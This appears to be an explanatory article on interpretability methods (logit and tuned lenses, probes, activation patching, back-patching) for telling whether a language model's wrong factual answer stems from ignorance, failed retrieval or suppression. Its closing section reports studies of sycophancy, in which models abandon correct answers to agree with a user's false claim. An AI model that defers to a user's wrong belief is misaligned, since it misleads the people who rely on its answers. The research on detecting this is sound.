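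For factual questions, the last pattern would fit ignorance, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The second pattern would fit either retrieval failure or suppression. Villuri and colleagues have tested the method only on logic and grid problems, and calculating each AUROC requires hundreds of similar questions. A single wrong answer about Australia provides only one set of probe scores and one set of logits, which is too little to show which pattern applies.

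## What does the logit lens show about an answer that was lost on the way?

A probe needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The logit lens needs none, because it uses the model's own output step. The model normally applies that step once, to the vector that leaves the last layer. A tester can apply it to the vectors at earlier layers as well, which gives a set of next-token probabilities for each layer l:

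p(l) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the residual-stream vector after layer l, usually at the last token of the prompt. LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and W_U is the matrix that turns it into one logit per vocabulary token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the formula leaves out everything the remaining layers would have added and shows which token has the highest logit without it.

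The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 using GPT-2, where the probabilities move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. With an open model, a tester can track the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" across the layers and look for the point where the right answer, "Canberra", becomes less probable than "Sydney".

### Lenses that adjust for the layer

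The formula assumes that an intermediate layer represents a token in the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is often untrue. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased towards some tokens at nearly every depth, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by less than 0.01 bits.

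Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's vector into the form that the output step expects:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l), trained to make the lens match the model's final output as closely as possible while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The trained lens is much less biased than the logit lens.

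The training target is a problem for diagnosing errors, however, because the translation learns to predict the model's final output, which in these cases is the wrong answer. It could learn that questions about capitals are usually answered with a large city, and so show "Sydney" at a layer where the model has not yet reached that answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires intermediate steps that are not written out.

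Anthropic researchers proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens replaces the learned translation with a matrix that records how small changes at layer l affect the final layer on average across a thousand texts. It can read earlier layers than the logit lens can, though roughly the first third of the model remains hard to interpret. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

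In their standard forms, all three lenses work with single tokens. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into several pieces, the tester can follow only the first piece, which other answers may share.

### What each diagnosis should look like

Suppose a 32-layer model answers "Sydney", and the logit lens gives "Canberra" one of these three sets of (invented) probabilities:

| After layer | Never rises | Rises weakly | Rises, then falls |
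|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 55% |
| 28 | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| 32 (output) | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The first curve is supposed to indicate ignorance, because the model has no capital to retrieve. The second suggests a retrieval failure in which the signal for the fact was too weak, and the third suggests suppression.

The third curve does occur when the prompt is known to be misleading. Belrose and colleagues gave three models examples with wrong answers before each test question, which asked how two sentences were related. Accuracy measured through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to the level of guessing by the last layer.

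But inferring the cause of a wrong answer from a curve is harder than predicting the curve from a known cause. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a lens reading shows what information a vector contains, but not which information the model uses or what it will write.

### One fact, two wordings

Jiang and colleagues tested the curves on facts that Llama-2-7B-chat could state. They wrote several wordings for each type of fact, over 30,000 prompts in all, and looked for facts that the model gave correctly under one wording but not another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

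For each type of fact, Jiang and colleagues found the layer at which the right answer most often ranked first. Averaged over all types, the right answer ranked first at that layer in 78% of successful cases and 31% of failed ones, and was in the top five in 93% and 57%. They therefore attribute most failures to the model not extracting the right answer, and only a minority to the model losing it late. Near the end of the model, MLPs pushed the right answer down and the wrong one up, while attention had less effect.

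The 31% figure is for one layer, so the right answer could have ranked first at some layer in a larger share of failures. In 22% of successful recalls, the right answer did not rank first even at the best layer, so a model may still be about to give the right answer when the lens does not rank it first.

Some failures may also be due more to phrasing than to recall. In a sample of about 200 failures, only a little over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were noncommittal or irrelevant. In the Barrow example, the model produced "not" where "mathematics" should have been. The lens at that position reads the model's prediction for the next token, so it might miss an answer the model had recalled if the model was about to begin a full sentence.

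The model had given each of these facts correctly when the question was worded differently, so the flat curves were retrieval failures, except where that correct answer was a lucky guess. But a model that didn't know the fact would also produce a flat curve, so the first column of the table cannot establish ignorance.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish correct answers from hallucinations, using the probability of the model's own first output token at each layer, measured with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. It was right 88% of the time. It did not sort the hallucinations by cause, and it couldn't have learned to recognise ignorance, because the data consisted of facts the model could state. The researchers split the probability curves randomly between training and testing, so the same question templates probably occurred in both, and accuracy on new kinds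 of question could be lower.

In the logit lens, the wrong outputs appeared only in the last two layers, but in the tuned lens they were often visible from the start. Jiang and colleagues interpret this early appearance as the model guessing before it has processed the question. The tuned lens could also produce this pattern because it is trained to predict the final output from early layers.

### Can the right answer surface by accident?

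A tester who searches every layer for the right answer may find it by chance. If an unrelated token had a 1% chance of entering the top 1% at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, it would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but taking the best of many layers still inflates the number of hits.

"Canberra" may also rise in the ranking merely because the prompt mentions Australia. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, corrects for such accidental hits. The researchers count how often a name is among the top 100 tokens, average over a range of layers chosen in advance, and subtract the rate for a control name.

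In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, a different paper from Sok and colleagues' similarly titled study of first-token cues, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) applied a stricter control to factual errors. Ruscio and Thompson asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models (1 to 8 billion parameters) 500 questions each from PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity. Each prompt began with three solved examples so that the model would start its reply with the answer.

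For every error, they compared the gold answer with up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. They recorded the highest probability that each answer's first token reached at any layer between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. They called the error "readable" if the gold answer's peak was the highest. Searching many layers gave the gold answer no advantage, because they searched the same layers for the wrong answers.

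The logit lens ranked the correct answer above eight competitors in 23 to 42% of errors, depending on the model. Chance would give 11%. A tuned lens did so in 33 to 43% of errors and a trained probe in 27 to 31%. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, stayed close to chance at 10 to 15%. So in many errors, the middle layers contain information that favours the correct answer.

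The model may know less than the full fact. The wrong answers belonged to other subjects, so a model that knows only that a person is French could favour Lyon over Lima and Osaka. For Australia's capital, the competitors might be Oslo and Lima, and "Canberra" would beat them just because it is Australian. A better test would include Sydney and Melbourne. Facts from after the model's training cutoff could be a further control.

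Whether a single error counts as readable also depends on the lens. Of the errors that were readable with either the logit lens or the tuned lens, only 36 to 59% were readable with both. In just 10 to 16% of cases, the error was readable with all three methods.

### A readable answer is not a nearly spoken one

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether readable errors are near misses, in which the model almost gave the right answer. They edited the model's final vector, increasing its component in the direction of the gold token to the level typical of the model's correct answers.

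The edit put the gold token first in 83 to 92% of all errors, but it would do this whether or not the model had stored the fact, so its success doesn't show that the model knew the answer. Comparing readable with unreadable errors is more informative, and answers that were readable in the middle layers turned out to be no easier to bring out at the end. Among errors where the gold token was about equally far behind, the edit worked less often on the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three models the difference could be noise.

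Many of the right answers also started at a disadvantage. In 67 to 82% of errors, the model's average final vector, which carries nothing specific to the question, already favoured the wrong token. This preference partly followed how common each token is. A name like "Sydney" could therefore win even when the evidence for "Canberra" was still present, which would produce the second curve in the table. But frequency is only a small part of the explanation, because removing its direction from the final vector put the right token first in only 2 to 5% of errors.

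In an earlier version of the study, Ruscio and Thompson accidentally normalised the last layer's vector twice. The lens's top token then matched the model's own only 16 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and they later withdrew one of their conclusions. A tester should first check that the lens, applied to the last layer, reproduces the model's output.

### The right letter count, then the wrong one

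Letter counting seems to be a clear case of a model having an answer and then losing it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026). The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", while LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly regardless of the word.

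Yet probes trained on the activations at the end of the word read the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. They were tested on words absent from their training data, and they worked even when the model's final answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some information was lost on the way.

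Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. This gap widened sharply at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the last layer added about 9 percentage points and the last MLP another 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase came from the last MLP, about 7.5 points. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

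The researchers call this suppression, but the widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks. They measured the gap only on wrong answers, where the wrong token had to move ahead at some layer. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer rises, even if the right one never led. The probes are better evidence because they show that the count was available before the late layers produced "1" or another habitual answer.

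A letter count also differs from a stored fact, because a model can count the i's in "distribution" from its spelling without having learned that there are three. If it gets the count wrong, it has failed to use the result of a calculation. The experiment shows that late layers can override information from earlier ones, but not how often this happens when a model recalls a capital or a birthplace.

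### Reading one attribute of the subject

Researchers usually use the logit lens to look for the answer at the end of the prompt. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looks for it at the subject instead. The vector at "England" may contain the country's capital, language and continent at once, even if none of them is the next token. The paper's attribute lens reads one chosen attribute from that vector.

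To build a lens for capitals, they took eight examples of countries and their capitals. For each, they measured how small changes in the country's vector s altered the final vector from which the model predicts the capital. Averaging these effects gives a matrix W and a constant vector b, which together approximate the model's own route from country to capital:

LRE(s) = β · W · s + b

W underestimates the size of the changes, and the number β corrects for this. Applying the output step to LRE(s) then ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible capital. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of answers, this lens can produce a name that was not among its examples.

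Hernandez and colleagues tested it on facts that GPT-J normally completed correctly. They used two kinds of prompt, with 11,891 of each. In the first, they stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. In the second, they stated the falsehood once and added "Repeat exactly".

| Prompt | Right answer first in the output | Right answer first in the attribute lens | Right answer in the lens's top three |
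|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Falsehood, then "Repeat exactly" | 3% | 63% | 78% |

GPT-J gave the right answers when the prompt did not include the false statements, so we know that adding them caused the wrong answers. In more than half of these cases, the lens still showed the right answer at the subject. This is good evidence that the false statements often left the recalled fact intact.

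The test included no facts that GPT-J had never learned, so it doesn't show how often the lens would produce the right answer for such a fact. A tester would need that rate before using the lens to rule out ignorance.

Failing to find the answer with the logit lens proves little, because some facts are not stored in a form that the lens can read. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's predictions for this relation more than 6% of the time. For almost half of the 47 relations they studied, the attribute lens matched more than 60% of predictions. A tester who doesn't find the answer should therefore check that the lens works for other facts of the same type that the model gets right before interpreting the result.

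### Removing the wrong answer

A positive reading also needs a check that the right answer could have reached the output. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, by presenting falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways, such as asserting them or taking them for granted in a question about something else. When the model accepted a falsehood, they labelled the truth "suppressed" if its token ranked high enough in the Jacobian lens, and "not represented" otherwise.

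Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens to identify 25 cases of suppression. They then removed the false answer's direction from the residual stream in the later middle layers while the model wrote its reply. The right answer returned in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random direction or an unrelated token's direction never restored it.

In those 11 cases, the false answer prevented the model from giving a right answer that it could still produce. In the other 14, the lens reading is the only evidence for the label "suppressed". The label "not represented" isn't reliable evidence of ignorance either, because pressure such as a user's stated opinion might keep a known answer from appearing in the lens.

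## What can causal tracing and activation patching establish about a failed recall?

A lens shows which answers an internal vector favours, but not whether the rest of the model uses that information. A tester can find out by changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, the tester copies an internal state from one run of a model (the source run) into another (the target run). If the target run's answer changes from wrong to right, the copied state caused the change.

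### Breaking a recall and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know which states matter when a model recalls a fact correctly. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the tester saves every internal state.
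2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, the tester repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

The total effect (TE) is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of it the single state repairs:

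TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the right answer in each run. Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered this probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. At that token, restoring only the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and they used this conclusion to choose where to edit the model.

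Causal tracing starts with a fact the model recalls correctly. If the model gets a fact wrong even without added noise, there is no correct run from which to restore activations, so the tester has to find activations for the right answer somewhere else.

### Patching between two prompts

The source of a patch can be a second natural prompt. The difference between the two prompts then determines what the patch traces, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the target is "The Colosseum is in", a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while a patch from the same sentence in Italian traces the language. For a failed recall, the natural choice is two wordings of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't.

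Testers often measure the result by the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They then express it as a share of the gap between the two runs:

R = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD source − LD target)

Suppose "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 4 in the source run and trails by 2 in the target run. After the patch it leads by 1, so the model now answers correctly. Here R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the patch has closed half the gap. The answer can also stay wrong at the same R. If "Canberra" had trailed by 6 in the target run, closing half the gap would still leave it behind by 1.

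The tester can also copy the failed run's state into the successful run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this tests whether the good state was necessary for the answer, while copying the good state into the failed run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If two routes through the model each carry the answer, restoring either will repair the recall, but breaking only one will do little damage. If the answer needs two states together, breaking either one ruins the recall, and restoring only one does not repair it. A single patch that fails to restore the answer is therefore poor evidence that the state is irrelevant.

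Suppose that copying the failed state into the successful run above lowers Canberra's lead only from 4 to 3. The same state then accounts for 3 units of logit difference in one direction and 1 in the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace this discrepancy to an interaction between the patched state and the rest of the model:

INT = 4 − 3 − 1 + (−2) = −2

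The terms are the logit differences in the successful run, the successful run with the failed run's state patched in, the failed run with the successful run's state patched in, and the failed run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two patching directions rank attention heads by importance. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The tasks involved grammar, names and numbers, but studies of factual recall should probably also use prompts that differ as little as possible and patch in both directions.

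### How much depends on the noise and the metric?

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated causal tracing on 145 pairs of factual prompts, either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

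They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. In a separate test, GPT-2 small had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Certain attention heads normally gave the right name 58% of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%, whereas exchanging the names left the heads working normally. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

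The choice of metric can change which part of the prompt looks important. In tests that replaced the subject, the MLPs' effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times their effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference, partly because a probability already near zero can't fall much further, which hides any component that makes the right answer less likely.

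The same floor affects tests on wrong answers, where the right answer often starts with a tiny probability. A patch that adds 2 to its logit raises a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.7%, so a tester who looked only at the probability could easily dismiss a substantial effect.

Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects, and that the peak for single layers was fairly weak. A strong result for a block of layers therefore does not show that any one of them holds the fact.

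### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu and colleagues sorted between 24,000 and 31,000 wrong answers from each of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J into two groups. They counted an error as an extraction failure if the right answer ranked high at the subject, and as an enrichment failure if it never did. They then applied causal tracing to these errors.

To measure what each part of the model contributed to an error, they used the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities:

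y = ln(P(wrong answer) / P(right answer))

They first ran the question normally, which gave a positive y. They then added noise to the subject, kept the noise that made the model favour the right answer, and called the result a truthful run. They swapped single states between the two runs and measured the change in y. Early MLPs at the subject had the largest effect in enrichment failures, while upper-layer attention just before the answer had the largest effect in extraction failures. This fits the account in which early layers enrich the subject and upper layers extract the attribute.

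However, the sorting rule easily counts a failure as an extraction failure, because an answer that is merely related to the subject can pass, and it has to pass at only one layer. A stricter cut-off would reclassify some extraction failures as enrichment failures.

A more serious problem with the truthful run is that noise can make the right answer more likely than the wrong one just by lowering the wrong one's probability. Random noise contains no information about Australia's capital, so it can't give the model a fact it lacks. Suppose "Sydney" has a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 5%, and noise reduces them to 1% and 2%. The value of y falls from about 2.5 to −0.7 and the run counts as truthful, although the model has become less likely to say "Canberra".

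Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens. Noise made the right answer beat the wrong one in 55% of attempts for extraction failures, and in 14% for enrichment failures, where the right answer had supposedly never emerged at the subject. They take the 55% to mean that the model was one step away from the right answer. But in extraction failures, the subject was also more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, so adding noise to the subject should hurt the wrong answer more. The states that matter most in this test may be the ones that carry the wrong association.

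The paper's description of its method adds to the uncertainty. The paper accepts noise whenever y is below 1, so the wrong answer can still be up to 2.7 times as probable as the right one. It also describes the patch as going from the wrong run into the noisy run in one place, and from the noisy run into the wrong run in another. The two directions can give different results.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to promote the right answer in the MLPs and to favour it over the wrong one in attention. On reworded versions of the training questions, Llama-2 reached 48%, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. This training may be a useful repair, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because it supplied the answers.

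### The source run already has the answer

Patching from a second prompt has the same weakness. The source run must contain the right answer, or at least something that leads to it. A successful patch shows that the target run's later layers can use the copied state, but not that the failed run, or even the model's parameters, held the fact.

The problem is clearest at the last layer. If the tester replaces the final vector of the failed run with one that produces "Canberra", the model will output "Canberra" whether or not its weights store Australia's capital. Patching at an earlier layer leaves more of the computation to the failed run, but the copied state may still contain the answer.

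If the model never learned the fact, no natural source run exists, apart from lucky guesses. If a different wording of the question produces the right answer, that answer is already evidence that the fact is stored, and patching then helps to locate the failure. When a false sentence in the prompt causes the error, the obvious source is the same prompt without that sentence.

What a successful patch says about the model's knowledge therefore depends on where the state came from:

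| Source of the copied state | Could the patch correct an error about a fact the model never learned? |
|---|---|
| The same question in a wording that works | Only if the model guessed right in the source run |
| A prompt that states the answer | Yes |
| Another model that knows the answer | Yes |
| The same kind of question about another subject | Only by a lucky guess |
| The failed run itself | Only by a lucky guess |

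In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers. A good source prompt for patching was hard to find, because a prompt about someone else would add irrelevant differences and one about the same person would trigger the same conflict. They therefore trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies and used its states as the source.

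Patching the best single attention layer switched the answer in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 to 67% in three other models. On real facts that had changed or were in dispute, it switched the answer in only 14 to 43% of cases. Pham and colleagues had trained the first model on both answers, so they knew it had seen the fact. Without that knowledge, a successful patch could mean the second model had supplied the fact.

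*Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses a similar method on models that answer questions about images. Copying early MLP outputs into them from the original text-only model recovered some of the lost performance. This is good evidence that those layers matter for recall, but again the missing information came from a model that had already recalled it.

### Borrowing a state from another fact

A better choice is a source run that cannot contain the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained Pythia-410M on invented countries and their capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed 99.5% of these statements correctly, but it never gave the right capital after the prompt "- Capital of X:".

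A second model received the same training on the same facts, but had earlier been trained on other countries' capitals in five formats. It correctly answered 97.7% of the prompts that the first model got wrong. Both models had learned the facts about equally well, but only the second had learned to retrieve them from this kind of prompt.

Jang and colleagues then copied the first model's state at the last token of a successful prompt into the failing prompt at layer 4. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3% when both prompts asked about the same country, and to 95.1% when they asked about different countries. Even states from questions about currencies and populations restored the correct answer more than 90% of the time, while a random state of the same size never did.

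States patched in from a run about another country can't supply this country's capital, so the right answer must have come from the failing prompt's other states and the model's parameters. These errors were therefore retrieval failures. Because the capitals were invented, the model also couldn't have reached the right answer by a lucky guess, as it might have with real capitals.

At layer 4, the patch works much like rewording the question. Most of its effect came from replacing the final colon with "is", and even a state from a prompt that named no country recovered 73% of the answers. Rewriting the prompt to end in "is" recovered 94.8%. By layer 6, the useful part of the state was more than just the last word. The state from the prompt with no country recovered only 2%, while states from prompts about other countries still recovered 70 to 78%.

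Jang and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on facts they had taught the models in a fixed form, and they don't claim to explain every retrieval failure. Still, their control is easy to reuse. For the Australian error, a tester could copy a state from "The capital of France is" into the failing prompt. If the model then answers "Canberra" instead of "Paris", the answer did not come from the copied state. The tester would still have to check how often the same patch produces a right answer for facts the model can't have learned.

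The patched state can also come from the model's own written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying the state at each token of a reasoning chain into a prompt that asks only for the answer. Even a chain that ended in a wrong answer can contain a state that produces the right one. The tester hasn't supplied the answer, but the model may have worked it out while reasoning instead of recalling it. The method also uses three late layers, so a chain of 200 tokens gives 600 patches, and one of them could produce the right answer by luck.

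### Giving the failed run a second pass

Back-patching uses no outside source. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues selected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both halves correctly when asked separately. They excluded questions the model could answer from a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

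Their explanation is that the model may identify Lennon too late. If early layers store the fact about his wife, and the model reaches "John Lennon" only after those layers, it can no longer retrieve that fact. Some of their measurements support this. In Llama-3-8B, the performer or other linking entity first became readable around layer 12 in failed questions and layer 9 in successful ones. But the delay appeared in only four of the six models.

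In back-patching, the tester runs the failed question, saves the state at one token in a later layer, then runs the question again with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The early layers can then process information that the later layers computed in the first run.

Back-patching produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. Because no outside run supplied the answer, a success is better evidence that the model held the facts than a success with an ordinary patch would be. In this experiment, the model's answers to the separate questions had already shown that it held them. Back-patching could be more informative for a single-fact question with no such evidence, but Biran and colleagues did not test it on questions of that kind.

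Trying many layer pairs also raises the success rate. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. The real rate of lucky successes is probably much lower, because similar pairs give similar results and the successes in Llama-2-13B clustered in particular layers. A useful control would count how often the same search produces some other chosen name. Biran and colleagues also note that the method is impractical for answering questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

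Later papers offer another explanation of why back-patching works. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as making up for weak recall in the early layers, and *CaKE* (2025) describes it as amplifying a signal that is present but too weak. The failure would be one of retrieval whether the first fact arrived too late or too weakly. *Back Attention* (2025) builds on the idea to fix the failure, adding a component that lets lower layers use the states of higher ones.

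### When the rest of the model compensates

Testers can also look for the parts responsible for an answer by removing them one at a time. This method is less reliable because other parts may compensate, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its contribution. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the repair was imperfect and varied from one attention head to another.

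Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, can hide the removed component's importance. If a model still recalls a fact after an attention head is removed, the intact model may still have relied on that head. Similarly, removing a component that favours "Sydney" might not bring back "Canberra" if other components then promote "Sydney" in its place.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation is already under way before anything is removed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. When they weakened these neurons' signal step by step, the contributions of many later components changed in proportion. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 opposed the signal,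 and did so less as it weakened. Removing the signal therefore also reduced the opposition to it, without any backup having to switch on.

These brakes make suppression harder to diagnose. Ahmad and colleagues tested only statements that the models judged correctly, yet some components opposed the right verdict throughout. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of them lowered the combined margin for the right verdicts by 5.7, when the model's total margin was 18.8. A tester who finds a late MLP pushing down "Canberra" in a failed run should check whether it does the same when the model answers correctly. If it does, its opposition alone can't explain the error.

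### Right answers by the wrong route

A patch can also succeed through a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary recall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) showed how this can happen when a tester changes only one direction in a vector. That direction may combine two components, one that differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output, and another that is normally dormant but can change the output. The patch activates the dormant component, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model normally uses the whole direction.

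*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push internal states outside their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Back-patching seems especially prone to this problem, since it puts a late-layer state where the model normally has an early-layer one.

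In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure how often patches mislead. The pathways did nothing on the study's ordinary prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly which patches worked only because of them. Checking whether the patched state looked natural did not help identify these patches. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural states had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing.

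Liu and Chen did better by restricting every later unit to the values it takes in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This detected patches that succeeded by the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their normal range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

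In GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted in them, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches. In Qwen2.5-7B it flagged about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task, but only for patches that the researchers had optimised to change the answer while avoiding the directions the model normally uses. Copying a whole state between two natural runs seems safer than searching for a direction that changes the answer, although Liu and Chen did not test factual recall.

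Even a patch that takes a natural route may not identify what went wrong in a particular run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching experiments usually support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, and that claims about one input need stronger evidence. A tester can rerun a failed prompt exactly and show that a patch would have corrected that answer. But several patches might correct it, just as Hochman and colleagues found two separate sets of layers that could each support the recall of most facts. The patch that worked shows one way to repair the error, but it may not have been applied where the recall first failed.

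## When the prompt pushes towards a falsehood, is the right answer overridden or never formed?

Deleting a false statement from the prompt and asking again can confirm that the statement suppressed the right answer, but it doesn't show how. Suppose a user writes "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney" and the model agrees. The model may have recalled Canberra in its middle layers and replaced it with Sydney in later ones (late override), or the user's claim may have steered recall towards Sydney from the start, so that Canberra never reached the last token (early redirection). A probe or the logit lens could still find "Canberra" in the failed run after a late override, but might find no trace of it after an early redirection. A tester who didn't think of deleting the user's sentence could then mistake the error for ignorance.

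### How hard does an opinion push?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, measured sycophancy in seven open models of about 7 billion parameters, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before each question, the user claimed to believe a randomly chosen wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

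This includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so it is not the rate of suppression. A model that guesses among four options picks the user's option a quarter of the time without being influenced. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) counted only questions that a model answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong option, as in "I think the answer is B", assistant models with 7 to 8 billion parameters switched to it on 12 to 52% of these questions.

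Yao and colleagues also separated the strength of the push from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the right answer's lead over the named wrong one as a difference in log-probability, and then calculated:

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the right answer's original lead. If "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 3 and the push from the user's opinion is 2, the model still answers "Canberra". If the lead is only 1, the same push produces "Sydney". Within each model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. So the push may be just as large when a model keeps its answer as when it switches.

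Mentioning a wrong answer can push a model towards it even when nobody endorses it. On MMLU, the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. A tester who restores the right answer by deleting a user's claim should therefore also try replacing the claim with a neutral mention of the same answer. If the error comes back, the mention alone was enough to cause it.

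### The opinion arrives before the answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* uses the logit lens to track how strongly Llama-3.1-8B favours the right and wrong options from layer to layer. In the first ten layers, the model favours neither. Between about layers 16 and 19, it comes to favour the right option if the prompt contains no opinion, and the user's option if it does. With an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", so there is no strong preference to override in later layers, despite what the title suggests.

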